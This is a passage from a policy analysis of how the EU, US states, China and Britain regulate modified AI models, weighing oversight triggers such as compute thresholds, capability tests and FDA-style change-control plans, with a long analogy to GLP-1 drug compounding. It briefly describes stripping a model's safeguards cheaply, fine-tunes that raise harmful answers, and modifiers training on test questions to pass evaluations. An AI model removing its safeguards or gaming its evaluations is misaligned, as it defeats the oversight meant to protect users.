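If the start-up does have to count the original compute, it would have to publish a short report with its model's release date, languages, types of output, intended uses and restrictions. It would not have to assess catastrophic risk or publish test results. If it failed to report an incident in New York, the attorney general could not seek the act's main civil penalties, because the penalty clause names only large frontier developers.

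The test is based on all of a company's revenue, including revenue unrelated to AI. An established company in another industry can therefore count as large, while a start-up with billions of dollars from investors but few sales does not, and neither does a charity or an individual. Curl's example is Airbnb, which uses Qwen extensively. If Airbnb fine-tuned a big enough model for customer service and had to count the compute used to train the original model, it would be a large frontier developer. He suggests counting all the compute but limiting the law to companies with a substantial AI development business. New York also exempts accredited universities in the state to the extent that they do academic research on AI models.

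Original developers have some control over when an update counts as a new release. They must publish a new report before releasing a "substantially modified version" of a frontier model, and large developers explain in their own frameworks how they decide whether a change is substantial. The enacted text of SB 53 is unlikely to make original developers responsible for versions that unrelated people modify, although one commentary, *More on SB 53*, warned that California could hold them responsible. The duty to publish falls on a frontier developer that is about to make a model available to others, and Google is not making a model available when a stranger uploads a modified Gemma.

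### Derivatives in California's vetoed bill and in Congress

California had earlier considered making someone responsible for every derivative of a large model. SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have regulated very large models and their "covered model derivatives". These included exact copies, copies combined with other software, and versions with limited fine-tuning. A California State Assembly analysis defines "post-training modification" broadly, to include giving a model access to tools and removing its safeguards.

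Legislators changed the dividing line several times. An earlier draft, discussed in *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, put it at 25 percent of the original compute. A later version used a fixed 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The version described in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* also had a cost test, which made the fine-tuner responsible for a model that cost at least $10 million to fine-tune and the original developer responsible for one that cost less. The bill would thus have settled who was responsible below the line, which the EU guidelines do not. It would also have required original developers to take reasonable care over changes by strangers. Its shutdown duty was narrower, applying only to copies under the developer's control and not to weights that others had downloaded.

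SB 53 and the acts modelled on it have no such category. Someone who removes a frontier model's safeguards using little compute probably has no duties under these laws, and the original developer is not responsible for that person's version.

Congress has passed no general law on frontier models, and its 2026 bills are still proposals, so they do not yet bind modifiers. Cooley reports that the White House has urged Congress to override state AI laws. If Congress did so without addressing modified models, even the limited duties that states place on modifiers could disappear.

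### China's registration route and Britain's image offence

China regulates public services more than models. Its Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services have applied since August 15, 2023. A provider whose public service could influence public opinion must pass a security assessment and file with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the national internet regulator. Applications that directly call a model already on file only have to register with a local office. By the end of 2024, the regulator had recorded 302 filings and 105 local registrations.

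Of these regimes, this one comes closest to the American exemption for compounding. The state has already examined the original model, so it requires less of people who build on it. But this lighter route covers only applications that use the filed model directly. A company that retrains the weights and offers the result to the public will probably need its own filing. The measures exclude organizations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China, so they would not apply to a Chinese clinic with an internal model.

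Britain has no general AI act, but its government has proposed a criminal offence aimed at one kind of modified model. The Crime and Policing Bill, introduced in February 2025, would make it a crime to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator made or adapted to create child sexual abuse images. The maximum sentence would be five years in prison. The House of Commons passed the bill in June 2025, but the offence would apply only once the government brings it into force.

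The offence has no compute or revenue threshold, so it could apply to an individual who trains a small adapter, or even to someone who merely possesses one. But it is narrow and would not cover a text model that helps with malware. A prosecutor might also struggle to apply it to an image model whose maker had removed all its refusals without adapting it specifically for abuse images. Testing whether a model can generate such images is also legally risky, because the tester may produce illegal images. In November 2025 the government proposed an amendment to let authorized organizations do this testing.

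### Three modifiers under each regime

The table treats each modifier as operating in the jurisdiction concerned. The clinic's model is for its own staff, the start-up sells a general assistant to the public, and the anonymous uploader charges nothing.

| Regime | Clinic's small fine-tune | Start-up's large retraining | Anonymous upload without safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU rules on general-purpose models | Not a provider; far below one third | Provider of a model with systemic risk | Probably not covered; little compute and perhaps no commercial activity |
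| EU rules on high-risk systems | Probably not covered for structuring notes; probably covered from August 2028 if it recommends diagnoses | Covered only for a high-risk use, such as hiring from December 2027 | Probably not covered for the file alone |
| EU bans on intimate and child abuse imagery, from December 2, 2026 | Not covered | Covered if it can foreseeably make such images and lacks reasonable safeguards | Possibly covered if it is an image model; clearer for a working app |
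| California SB 53, in force | Not covered | Probably not covered; basic duties if the original compute counts | Probably not covered |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 1, 2027 | Not covered | As in California, without the main civil penalties | Probably not covered |
| Illinois SB 315, main duties from 2027 and 2028 | Not covered | As in California, with more doubt about the original compute | Probably not covered, with similar doubt |
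| US federal bills of 2026 | No duty unless enacted | No duty unless enacted | No duty unless enacted |
| China's generative AI measures, since August 2023 | Not covered while use is internal | Covered; probably needs its own filing | Unclear, since the measures concern services |
| Britain's proposed image-generator offence, once in force | Not covered | Not covered unless adapted to make child abuse images | A crime if made or adapted to create such images; otherwise not covered |

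## Choosing the test that brings a version under oversight

A trigger is the legal test that brings a modified version, or its maker, under oversight. European and American rules for general-purpose models mainly use training compute as the trigger, sometimes combined with revenue, but neither measures whether a version's safeguards still work. As a result, under most of these laws, someone who uses a day of computing to strip the safeguards from a powerful model has fewer duties than a start-up that spends $56 million making such a model better at coding.

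### Four standards for a trigger

Williams and colleagues propose that the trigger for oversight should track risk, be easy to measure, be hard to game and avoid catching too many modifiers. They argue that the law should ideally cover a modifier only if the change has raised risk to an unacceptable level, or is likely to, and if putting duties on the modifier as well as the original developer would meaningfully reduce that risk. A regulator can rarely observe either condition directly, so it needs a substitute. The table compares seven candidates. Williams and colleagues assess most of them, but not intended purpose or number of users.

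| Trigger | Tracks risk? | Easy to measure? | Hard to game? | Avoids catching too much? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used for the change | Partly for new capabilities; poorly for lost safeguards | Yes for the modifier; outsiders struggle to verify it | No; modifiers can split the work or switch methods | Yes, if the threshold is high |
| Type of change | Well for removing safeguards; poorly for fine-tuning in general | Usually | No; another technique may have the same effect | Not if it covers all fine-tuning |
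| Data used | Partly; the subject matters more than the amount | The amount, yes; the subject is open to dispute | No for the amount; somewhat for the subject | Only if the list of subjects is narrow |
| Measured change in behaviour or capability | Best, if the tests cover the right behaviour | No; someone has to test the finished version | Fairly, if the modifier doesn't choose the tests | Yes, with a sensible margin |
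| Intended purpose | Well for accidents in a known use; poorly for misuse | Yes for a finished product; no for a general-purpose model | No; the maker writes the statement of purpose | Yes, if the list of uses is short |
| Number of users | Well for the scale of accidents; poorly for misuse | Partly; hosts see downloads but not private use | No; re-uploading splits the count | Yes |
| Size of the modifier | Poorly | Yes | Partly; a company can use a separate entity | Spares small modifiers but catches harmless changes by large ones |

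A law could also use a general test, such as whether the modifier has reason to believe the change created an unacceptable risk. Williams and colleagues point out that a general test stays closer to the law's aim and needs fewer updates as techniques change, but leaves people unsure whether the law covers them.

Drug regulators have tried two kinds of test for deciding when compounding comes under oversight. In its 1992 guide, the FDA used whether a pharmacy compounded "inordinate amounts" of drugs. Regulators later used whether there was a prescription for a named patient. The prescription works as a test because a doctor outside the pharmacy writes it. No outsider writes anything comparable for a modified model, so an AI regime needs some other fact that a regulator can verify.

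### Half a million times below the threshold

Take a model with 70 billion weights that its developer trained on 15 trillion tokens. At six operations per weight per token, the training used

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × (1.5 × 10¹³) = 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP.

A third of this, the EU's indicative threshold, is 2.1 × 10²⁴. Fine-tuning all the weights on 10 million tokens uses

6 × (7 × 10¹⁰) × 10⁷ = 4.2 × 10¹⁸ FLOP,

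which is 500,000 times less than the threshold. The number of weights cancels out of the comparison. To reach one third, a modifier has to train on a third as many tokens as the original developer did, in this case five trillion.

Changes of this size can weaken safeguards. The harmless datasets that made Wang and colleagues' models less safe had 9,000 examples each. Even at 1,000 tokens per example, one pass through a dataset would use only nine million tokens. Their models had between 1.5 and 9 billion weights, so a model with 70 billion might react differently. However, the larger model did no better in the Japanese medical tests.

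A lower threshold would not solve the problem. Pistillo and Villalobos (2025), in *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes*, suggest 15 percent of the original compute. They derive it from a scaling law, a formula that relates a model's training compute to its prediction error. In the law they use, error falls in proportion to C^(−0.15), where C is compute. They treat a 2 percent fall in error as the smallest improvement that stands out from random variation. To achieve it, compute has to grow by a factor of

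0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or 14.4 percent, which they round up. The table shows how much fine-tuning the 70-billion-weight model would need to reach this and other thresholds.

| Threshold as a share of original compute | Compute in FLOP | Fine-tuning data needed to reach it |
|---|---|---|
| One third (EU guidelines) | 2.1 × 10²⁴ | 5 trillion tokens |
| 15 percent (Pistillo and Villalobos) | 9.5 × 10²³ | 2.25 trillion tokens |
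| 1 percent | 6.3 × 10²² | 150 billion tokens |
| 0.00007 percent | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ | 10 million tokens |

A compute threshold low enough to catch a small harmful fine-tune would also catch almost everyone who customizes a model. It cannot distinguish a harmful change from a harmless one that uses the same amount of compute.

The 15 percent figure is a reasonable estimate of when extra training makes a model generally more capable. Pistillo and Villalobos acknowledge exceptions even for capability. One training method greatly improved performance on some tasks with only 0.1 to 1 percent of the original compute.

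### The case for a high threshold

The best argument for a high compute threshold is legal certainty. A modifier can estimate its compute before it starts and know whether the rules will apply. With a test based on results, it finds out only after it has paid for the training. Hacker and Holweg, in *The regulation of fine-tuning*, accept a threshold as high as one third because it is predictable and enforceable, provided the law always combines it with a risk check.

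A high threshold also spares thousands of harmless modifiers. Fine-tuning typically costs less than 1 percent as much as pre-training, and modifiers publish about 200 new versions of Qwen alone every day. Williams and colleagues warn that compliance costs fall hardest on small firms, which may leave the market or ignore the law if they think enforcement is unlikely. The few modifiers above the threshold can usually afford to comply. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that 15 percent of the compute used to train a 10²⁶-operation model would cost more than $15 million.

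These are good reasons to keep a high threshold for the heaviest duties, such as those of a new provider in the EU, but they don't justify using compute as the only trigger. The changes that save a modifier the most money can also do the most damage to safeguards. Regulators would also have to largely trust the compute figures that modifiers report. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) notes that existing regimes have no independent technical way to verify reported compute or find undisclosed training runs.

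### Judging the data or the result

A law could instead base the test on the training data. The amount of data has the same weakness as compute, because a small dataset can remove safeguards. The data's subject is more informative, and a rule could cover anyone who trains a model on material about chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. But Williams and colleagues doubt that regulators can always separate such material from ordinary biology. A list of dangerous subjects would also miss damage from benign data, such as the news stories that raised one small Qwen model's rate of harmful answers by 19 points.

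Measuring the finished version comes closer to what a regulator wants to know. Pacchiardi, Burden and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework to Categorise Modified General-Purpose AI Models as New Models*, a study for the European Commission's research centre, propose giving the original and modified models the same tests. The tests produce a score for each of four broad cognitive capabilities, and the distance between the models is the sum of the absolute differences:

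d = |C₁ − C₁′| + |C₂ − C₂′| + |C₃ − C₃′| + |C₄ − C₄′|

Here C is the original model's score and C′ is the modified version's. If the distance between them exceeds a set limit, the regulator could treat the version as a new model. Successive changes in the same direction add up, so a modifier can't avoid the limit by splitting a large change into small steps.

The sum of the capability differences has drawbacks as a trigger for oversight. If one version gains two points on a single capability and another gains half a point on all four, both have a distance of 2, although the first may worry a regulator more. The largest single difference would separate them, at 2 and 0.5, but would not add up over successive changes. The sum also treats losses and gains alike, so a compressed copy that has lost skills can look as new as a version that has gained them.

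More seriously, capability scores don't measure whether a model refuses harmful requests. Pacchiardi and colleagues recognize that a model's tendencies, and therefore its risk, can change while its capabilities stay the same, but they leave this for future work. A trigger that catches lost safeguards would have to use the comparison of harmful answers described earlier, with the prompts, judge and margin fixed in advance. Pacchiardi and colleagues don't set a limit for their own measure either, because they consider the limit a policy choice.

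### Purpose, users and size

Intended purpose works best as a test for finished products. The clinic in Portugal can state that its model structures notes, and a regulator can ask for more evidence if the clinic starts using it to recommend diagnoses. But Pacchiardi and colleagues observe that general-purpose models have no intended purpose in the EU product law sense. CERRE's *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) adds that purpose is harder to identify for agents, which carry out tasks with some independence. A maker can write a narrow statement of purpose for a model that will do almost anything, and an anonymous uploader need not write one.

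A regulator can use the number of users to decide which versions to check first, because accidents with the most widely used versions could hurt the most people. But a threshold based on user numbers usually triggers oversight too late, and user numbers are a poor guide to the risk of misuse, for which a single user may be enough.

The modifier's size is easy to establish from revenue or staff numbers, but it is a poor guide to risk because one person can publish a widely used model. Size is more useful for setting paperwork requirements or fines once some other test has brought the modifier under the law.

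### Staying under a threshold

Any threshold gives people a reason to stay just below it, and the simplest way to do so is to split the work. Each of the start-up's four rounds, at 11 percent, would fall below even a 15 percent threshold. Pistillo and Villalobos would add the rounds together, for a total of 44 percent.

A company can also divide work between legal entities. Williams and colleagues give the example of an original developer that sets up a subsidiary to fine-tune its model on data the parent is not allowed to use. One remedy they mention is to hold whoever has economic control of the development responsible, even if another company does the training.

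Adding up compute fairly is harder when unrelated modifiers build on one another's work. Suppose three of them each use 12 percent of the original compute. Under a simple cumulative rule, the third would bring the total to 36 percent and be responsible for the other two changes. Anyone who later added a small adapter would be responsible for all three. It would be fairer to base each modifier's duties on its own work and that of its affiliates, and to use the chain's total only to decide when the model needs a new test.

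Under a draft of the EU guidelines, a modifier would also become a provider with systemic-risk duties if its work took the combined compute past 10²⁵ operations for the first time. Hacker and Holweg support this partial solution, which would stop several companies from building a very large model in pieces without any of them taking on those duties.

Modifiers can also switch to methods that need less training. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that distillation can cut the compute needed to as little as about a tenth, and suggest that regulators allow for this. Regulators might then count a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations as if it had used 10²⁶. Developers can also replace training compute by using more compute each time the model answers. Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times the usual amount per answer can replace about a hundredfold increase in training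 compute. According to *Beyond Training* (2026), no existing compute threshold imposes duties based on the compute a model uses to answer.

Triggers based on the type of change have a similar weakness. *Red Teaming AI Policy* (2025) describes how a company could steer a high-risk AI system with prompts instead of fine-tuning it, then argue that it had not substantially modified the system. The two methods may have the same effect on users.

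A modifier can't get around a test of results by switching methods, but can train the model on the test questions or choose a benchmark that the model passes. Regulators can limit this by keeping some prompts secret, as Google's evaluators did when they withheld prompts from MedGemma's developers.

### A combined test in three questions

Since every single trigger fails at least one of their standards, Williams and colleagues sketch a test that combines several. A regulator would ask:

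1. **Is the original model regulated?** If not, the modified version is outside the regime. The aim is to support existing rules on original models, not to extend oversight to models that nobody regulated in the first place.
2. **Has the modifier intentionally or knowingly altered the safeguards in a significant way?** If so, the regime covers the modifier. Regulators could make an exception if the original developer has shown that the model cannot pose an unacceptable risk even without safeguards.
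3. **If not, does the modifier have other reasons to believe that the change could have created an unacceptable risk?** Signs could include a warning from the original developer, much better performance on tasks used in high-risk fields, or a large amount of compute. If there is such a reason, the regime covers the modifier; otherwise it does not.

A covered modifier would have to register, explain what it changed, and state what the model is for. It would also have to show either that the change did not raise risk to an unacceptable level or that the modifier had reduced the risk by other means, such as new safeguards or a restricted environment.

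For the compute sign, Williams and colleagues suggest starting as high as 10 percent of the threshold that decides which original models the law regulates. If that threshold is 10²⁵ operations, the sign would start at 10²⁴. The start-up's 4 × 10²⁵ operations are well above that level, and the clinic's 3.6 × 10¹⁷ are far below it.

The test improves on current law by covering anyone who deliberately removes safeguards, however little compute they use. But it does so only if the original model is regulated, so its reach depends on how the regime chooses which original models to regulate. The 70-billion-weight model above, which took 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, is below the EU's threshold for systemic risk and the higher American thresholds. A regime that regulated only models above those thresholds would not cover someone who stripped this model's safeguards. The EU's basic rules for general-purpose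 models would probably include it.

### When nobody meant to weaken the safeguards

The combined test can miss versions that become unsafe by accident. Suppose a company fine-tunes a regulated model on ordinary medical data and, like UltraMedical, the new version gives unsafe answers to most of the dangerous medical queries it receives. The company did not knowingly alter the safeguards. It used little compute, received no warning from the original developer and has no test results showing a new dangerous capability. On a natural reading, the regime does not cover the new version.

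If a regulator took published research as giving every modifier reason to believe that fine-tuning may weaken safeguards, the test would cover almost everyone and lose its main advantage. Coverage also depends on which risks count as unacceptable, and a regime limited to catastrophes might not count bad medical advice as one.

Emphasizing knowledge also discourages testing. A company that never tests its version can say it had no idea the version was dangerous, but it loses that defense if it tests and finds a problem. The New England Compounding Center shipped drugs before it had their sterility results, and a trigger should not reward an AI modifier for releasing a version before it has safety results.

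Hacker and Holweg propose a different combination, treating a modifier as a provider if it used more than a third of the original compute or if "consequence scanning", a structured review of how the change could cause harm, revealed major risks. Connecting a model to an ordinary company archive would usually pass the scan, but connecting it to the files of a nuclear oversight agency probably would not. The scan covers tools and instructions as well as fine-tuning, and every modifier must consider risk before claiming an exemption.

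The scan still depends on foresight. Hacker and Holweg expect well-curated industrial data to raise few concerns, although they recognize that even minimal fine-tuning can change a model's behaviour unexpectedly. A sensible person reviewing a set of news stories would be unlikely to predict that fine-tuning on them would cause a 19-point rise in harmful answers.

Some safety losses don't show up as harmful answers to harmful requests. *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change* (2026) includes a sample report on a fine-tuned model whose rate of advising urgent care fell from 29.0 to 10.8 percent. A test of refusals would miss this drop, and so would a review that looked only for dangerous data.

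It would be better to base the test on a version's results than on its maker's knowledge. Anyone who distributes a version of a regulated model, or uses one where mistakes could seriously hurt people, would run a short standard comparison with the original, including tests for the intended use. A version that did worse than the original by more than a set margin would come under oversight regardless of what its maker knew or intended, though the maker's knowledge could still affect the penalty.

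This approach does less well at not catching too much, because many harmless modifiers would have to run a test. But the burden need not be large. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* (2026), which examines how to audit fine-tuning procedures, reports that a full audit of the kinds it studied takes minutes to hours of compute. Preparing good prompts and checking the answers would take longer, so the original developer or a regulator should supply a test that small modifiers can use. Private, low-stakes experiments could remain exempt.

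### Approving a range of changes in advance

Regulators can also decide in advance which changes to a product will not need a new review. The FDA does this for medical devices that contain AI. A device maker normally has to make a new submission before a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. Since December 2022, federal law has exempted changes that follow a plan the agency approved or cleared with the device.

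The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) asks for three parts, which the FDA's August 2025 version keeps:

- a description of the planned modifications
- a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, including the results that a new version must achieve
- an assessment of the benefits and risks, and of how the maker will reduce the risks

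Fibresolve, a system that helps diagnose a lung-scarring disease, shows how such a plan works. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* explains that the retrained version had to meet the same targets as the original for sensitivity (the share of people with the disease whom it detects) and specificity (the share of people without the disease whom it clears). No patient's data could appear in both training and testing. The developers also had to confirm that the new version was no worse than the previous one for particular groups of patients.

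The permission is limited. RAPS's *FDA issues much anticipated PCCP draft guidance* reports that planned changes must be specific and verifiable and keep the device within its intended use. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* warns that an approved plan does not allow unrestricted replacement of the model.

The FDA also guards against gradual drift. Some makers bring a device to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to an existing one. If the existing device has a change plan, they must compare the new device with the version from before any changes under the plan.

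The EU's exception for changes to high-risk AI systems that the provider planned in the conformity assessment works similarly. But *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the act does not specify how detailed the plan must be. If a provider could write "further fine-tuning as needed", the exception would cover almost any change.

Advance approval does well on three of the four standards. It tracks risk because each new version has to pass tests, it is hard to game because the maker sets the targets before seeing the results, and it spares routine updates from review. Its weakness is that a good plan takes work to write and check, though for a company that retrains often, this may well be less work than a separate review of every version.

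### What a plan for a general-purpose model would specify

Changes to a general-purpose model are harder to plan for than changes to a device like Fibresolve, which has one task and known measures of success. A device maker also writes a plan for its own changes, whereas outsiders usually modify a general-purpose model. And if no government approved the original model, there is no approval to attach a plan to. The original developer could instead publish a range of permitted changes, and a regulator could check that range and exempt modifiers who stay within it from further review.

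The developer could not define the range by the amount of fine-tuning alone. Pacchiardi and colleagues know of no way to guarantee how far a given amount will change a model's behaviour, and they doubt one will appear soon. Each new version, or at least each training procedure, would therefore need testing. *One Checkpoint, Many Runs* favours claims about a procedure's failure rate, because testing one version does not show how the next will behave. Testing the procedure would suit the clinic if it retrains every month with new notes, as long as it tests enough versions to see how much they vary.

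The table adapts the FDA's three parts, with the clinic as an example.

| Part of the plan | What it would have to specify | The clinic's MedGemma adapter |
|---|---|---|
| Description of modifications | The exact starting version; permitted methods, data, tools, languages and uses; changes to safeguards that are ruled out | An adapter trained on up to 20 million tokens of the clinic's notes, used only to structure notes in Portuguese |
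| Modification protocol | Prompts, judge, settings and number of runs; the largest acceptable loss in each category; who tests; what happens after a failure | The same Portuguese prompts for both models; no more than one extra harmful answer per hundred; separate limits for omitted drugs and wrong doses; no use until a failed version passes |
| Impact assessment | Harm that the tests could miss; the effect of several permitted changes together; misuse if the version spreads | The harm from a wrong dose in a structured note, and whether a doctor would notice it |

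The list of uses matters most because, without one, the developer would have to show that every permitted change is safe for everything the model can do, from writing poems to giving medical advice. A plan can be tested if it names a use as specific as structuring clinical notes, but probably not if it only says "healthcare." If the clinic began using its model to recommend treatment, the model would be outside the plan's range and need a new review, even if its weights had not changed.

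Modifiers should compare every version with the vetted original. If each modifier compared its version only with the previous one and accepted one extra harmful answer per hundred prompts, the 40th modified version could give 40 more harmful answers per hundred prompts than the original without anyone breaking the plan.

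## Keeping a customization exemption from covering mass-produced copies

Any rule that exempts small changes from review gives companies a reason to present a mass-market product as a collection of small changes. American drug regulators faced this problem between 2022 and 2026, when compounders supplied copies of two popular weight-loss drugs to a million or more people under laws written for customized medicine.

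The two drugs, semaglutide and tirzepatide, imitate GLP-1, a gut hormone that lowers blood sugar and appetite. Novo Nordisk sells semaglutide as Ozempic and Wegovy, and Eli Lilly sells tirzepatide as Mounjaro and Zepbound. Most patients inject them once a week.

### What counts as essentially a copy

Compounding law restricts copies of approved drugs because a patient who can take the original usually has no medical reason to take an unreviewed version. The restriction is looser for pharmacies than for outsourcing facilities.

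| | Traditional compounding pharmacy (section 503A) | Outsourcing facility (section 503B) |
|---|---|---|
| What the law forbids | Copying a commercially available drug "regularly or in inordinate amounts" | Copying an approved drug in any amount |
| What takes a product out of the rule | A change that, in the prescriber's judgement, makes a significant difference for an identified patient | A change that, in the prescriber's judgement, makes a clinical difference for a patient, unless the product is nearly identical to the approved drug |
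| Use of bulk active ingredients | Allowed for ingredients of approved drugs, among others | Only if the FDA has listed the ingredient as clinically needed or the drug is in shortage |
| Effect of a shortage | The FDA generally stops treating the drug as commercially available | The facility may copy the drug |

On April 1, 2026, the FDA explained how it applies the pharmacy rule to GLP-1 drugs. According to Foley & Lardner's *FDA Clarifies Policies for Pharmacy Compounders of GLP-1 Products*, a compounded drug is essentially a copy if it has the same active ingredient in the same, a similar or an easily substitutable strength, and the patient could take the commercial drug by the same route, such as injection. Adding vitamin B12 does not change this if the strengths are within 10 percent of the commercial products'. The FDA's January 2018 guidance already contained this test, although the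 law firm describes the 2026 explanation as the first time the agency had spelled it out.

A numerical margin is easy to check but also easy to evade. Wegovy's standard doses include 1 mg and 1.7 mg. A compounded dose of 1.35 mg is 35 percent above the first and 21 percent below the second. The FDA could still argue that a patient can easily substitute a standard dose, but it would have to do so for each product.

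### How shortages opened a mass market

The FDA keeps a list of drugs in short supply, and compounders may copy a drug while it is on the list. This exception makes sense when, for example, a factory closes and hospitals run out of an anaesthetic. Semaglutide injections went on the list in 2022 because demand had outgrown supply, and tirzepatide followed that December. The exception did not limit how many copies compounders could make or how many patients could come to depend on them.

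Telehealth companies, which connect patients with prescribers online, built a consumer business on compounded drugs. They advertised to the public, arranged prescriptions and sent the orders to compounders. *The Drug Compounding Policy Standoff*, from the American Action Forum, a Washington policy institute, reports that in late 2024 an industry group told the FDA that patients were filling more than 200,000 prescriptions a month for copies of Wegovy alone.

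The FDA took tirzepatide off its shortage list in October 2024. A trade group for outsourcing facilities sued in Texas, arguing that patients still had trouble finding the drug, and the agency agreed to reconsider. It reached the same conclusion on December 19, then declared the semaglutide shortage over on February 21, 2025. Each time, it gave pharmacies about 60 days and outsourcing facilities about 90 before acting against copies. The court refused to block either decision.

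### "Personalized" versions and the FDA's response

Sales continued after the grace periods ended. Many sellers switched to products with an added vitamin or a dose between the standard ones, and called them personalized. Novo Nordisk estimated that 1 million people were taking compounded GLP-1 drugs in 2025, and its chief executive put the number at about 1.5 million in early 2026. That July, *Compounders maintain a firm grip on the GLP-1 market* (Bilodeau, 2026) reported that nearly one in five patients were still using the cheaper versions.

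The FDA relied heavily on warning letters, which tell a company that the agency thinks it is breaking the law but impose no penalty. FDA's *Office of Compliance 2025 Annual Report* (2026) counts 58 letters sent to telehealth companies in 2025 over misleading claims for compounded drugs. Foley & Lardner's *GLP‑1 Compliance* describes 30 more on March 3, 2026, and Bloomberg Government's *FDA Warns Companies Over Misleading Claims of GLP-1 Copycats* (2026) reports another 25 in June. Some sellers had claimed that their products came from an "FDA-approved pharmacy", although the FDA does not approve pharmacies.

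These letters were mostly about marketing. The FDA can find a misleading claim by reading a website, but to show that a pharmacy is selling copies it may need the pharmacy's prescription records. A seller can also correct its website and keep selling the same product. The agency also restricted the supply of raw material with an import alert that lets in GLP-1 ingredients only from foreign makers on a "green list".

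The FDA reacted much faster in February 2026, when the telehealth company Hims & Hers launched a compounded semaglutide pill that competed with Novo Nordisk's own. BioSpace's *Hims & Hers’ Woes Compound as FDA Hits Company With Warning Letter* reports that FDA commissioner Marty Makary promised "swift action against companies mass-marketing illegal copycat drugs", and that the general counsel of the FDA's parent department referred the matter to the Justice Department. Novo Nordisk sued for patent infringement and said damages could reach hundreds of millions of dollars. Hims & Hers withdrew the pill within days of its launch. Because the company faced so many threats at once, it is hard to tell how much the compounding rules contributed to the withdrawal.

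The most informative action was the FDA's September 18, 2026 letter to Empower Pharmacy, a large compounder in Houston. CBS News' *Will an FDA crackdown curb access to cheaper GLP-1 weight-loss drugs?* reports the main charge, that Empower had made copies in "inordinate amounts". *美FDA警示Empower Pharmacy複方用藥 503A藥局合規性受嚴格檢視* (康, 2026), a Chinese-language summary of a law firm's analysis, gives the reasoning. Some prescriptions contained no judgement that the individual patient needed a different product, and others repeated the same statement of need across large numbers of patients. The FDA did not accept that adding vitamin B12 or niacinamide, another vitamin, made a significant difference, and it took the volume of production as a sign that the claimed differences were a pretext.

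The FDA also objected that telehealth platforms gave prescribers a menu of preset options. The contracts required independent judgement, but the agency held that this did not help if the software steered prescribers to a choice somebody had already made. The prescription requirement was supposed to put an outsider between the pharmacy and the patient, but here the outsider's judgement had become a step in the sales process.

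The FDA had warned Empower before 2026. FDA's *Warning Letter* (2017) told the company that some of its products did not meet the conditions of section 503A. A letter in April 2025 concerned production problems at its outsourcing facility, according to Fierce Pharma's *Texas outsourcer in Lilly's compounded tirzepatide lawsuit hit with FDA warning letter*. The inspection that led to the 2026 letter took place in November 2025, and the letter followed ten months later. A company can sell a great deal in that time, before it has to answer even a warning. JD Supra's *A “New Era” of Consumer Medicine?* suggests that the FDA itself may find relying on guidance and warning letters too cumbersome, and that Congress is unlikely to give it anything better soon.

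### What the injury reports cannot show

By July 31, 2025, the FDA had received 605 reports of adverse events involving compounded semaglutide and 545 involving compounded tirzepatide, some of them serious. One of the FDA's March 2026 warning letters cited three people who were directed to an emergency room after taking products from the compounder GenoGenix, according to BioSpace's *FDA Sends 30 Warning Letters To Continue Clampdown on Compounded GLP-1s*.

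The 1,150 reports can't show whether compounded versions are more dangerous than approved ones, or by how much. Dividing them by Novo Nordisk's estimate of 1 million patients gives roughly one per thousand, but this is not an injury rate. Traditional compounding pharmacies don't have to report adverse events to the FDA, so many cases probably never reach it. A report also doesn't establish that the drug caused the problem, and nausea and vomiting are common with the approved versions too. Some patients measured the wrong dose from a vial, which is a risk of the packaging and instructions more than of the ingredient. Laboratory tests of products bought from many sellers, or a comparison of medical records from both groups of patients, would provide better evidence of the difference in risk.

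The patient numbers are also uncertain. The prescription count came from the compounding industry, and the patient estimates came from a manufacturer that was losing sales. The FDA declared two shortages over without an independent count of the people who would have to change drugs.

### Four prescriptions a month and 5 percent out of state

Congress never put a number on "inordinate amounts". The FDA gave a rough one, stating that it does not intend to act against a pharmacy that fills four or fewer prescriptions for a particular copy in a calendar month. This is not a legal limit, so a pharmacy that fills five has not automatically broken the law.

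The limit of four prescriptions a month is low enough to separate custom compounding from mass production. Filling 200,000 prescriptions a month within it would take 50,000 pharmacies. All 26,000 community pharmacies that did some compounding in 2013 could together have filled only 104,000. But the limit applies to each product separately, so if the FDA counted every strength and every added vitamin as a new product, a pharmacy could multiply its allowance by offering more versions of the same drug.

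The other limit is the 1997 cap of 5 percent on out-of-state prescription orders, which does not apply where a state has signed an agreement with the FDA. The FDA did not finish the standard agreement until 2020. Pharmacies sued, and in 2021 a federal court sent the agreement back to the FDA because the agency had not properly considered the effect on small businesses. The FDA then said it would write a formal rule and not enforce the 5 percent limit in the meantime.

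The limit would have been hard to apply even without the lawsuit. Traditional pharmacies don't report their shipments to the FDA, so the agency didn't know how many orders they sent out of state or how many they filled in total. A percentage also favours large businesses. A pharmacy that fills 2 million prescriptions a year could send 100,000 out of state, while one in a border town that fills 2,000 would break the rule with its 101st out-of-state order. The limit also didn't cover sales within a state, so a pharmacy in Texas could reach about 30 million people without it ever applying.

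The American Action Forum suggests that Congress define "inordinate amounts" in measurable terms and clarify the role of telehealth platforms. Both changes would help, provided the definition also specifies which products to count together.

### Access, price and who gains from a crackdown

*'Selling and marketing snake oil'* (Pifer Parduhn, 2026) summarizes the argument that compounding GLP-1 drugs widens access, lowers prices and helps patients who need an individual version. *Compounding Pharmacies for Weight-Loss Drugs Are Booming. Should You Trust Them?* (Semuels, 2026) gives the example of Diane Kinkade, 72, who had prediabetes and high blood pressure but whose doctor thought the side effects of a GLP-1 drug outweighed the benefits. A telehealth site arranged a prescription after a brief questionnaire, and a compounding pharmacy supplied tirzepatide for $250 a month. Buying the brand-name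 drug directly from Eli Lilly would have cost $399.

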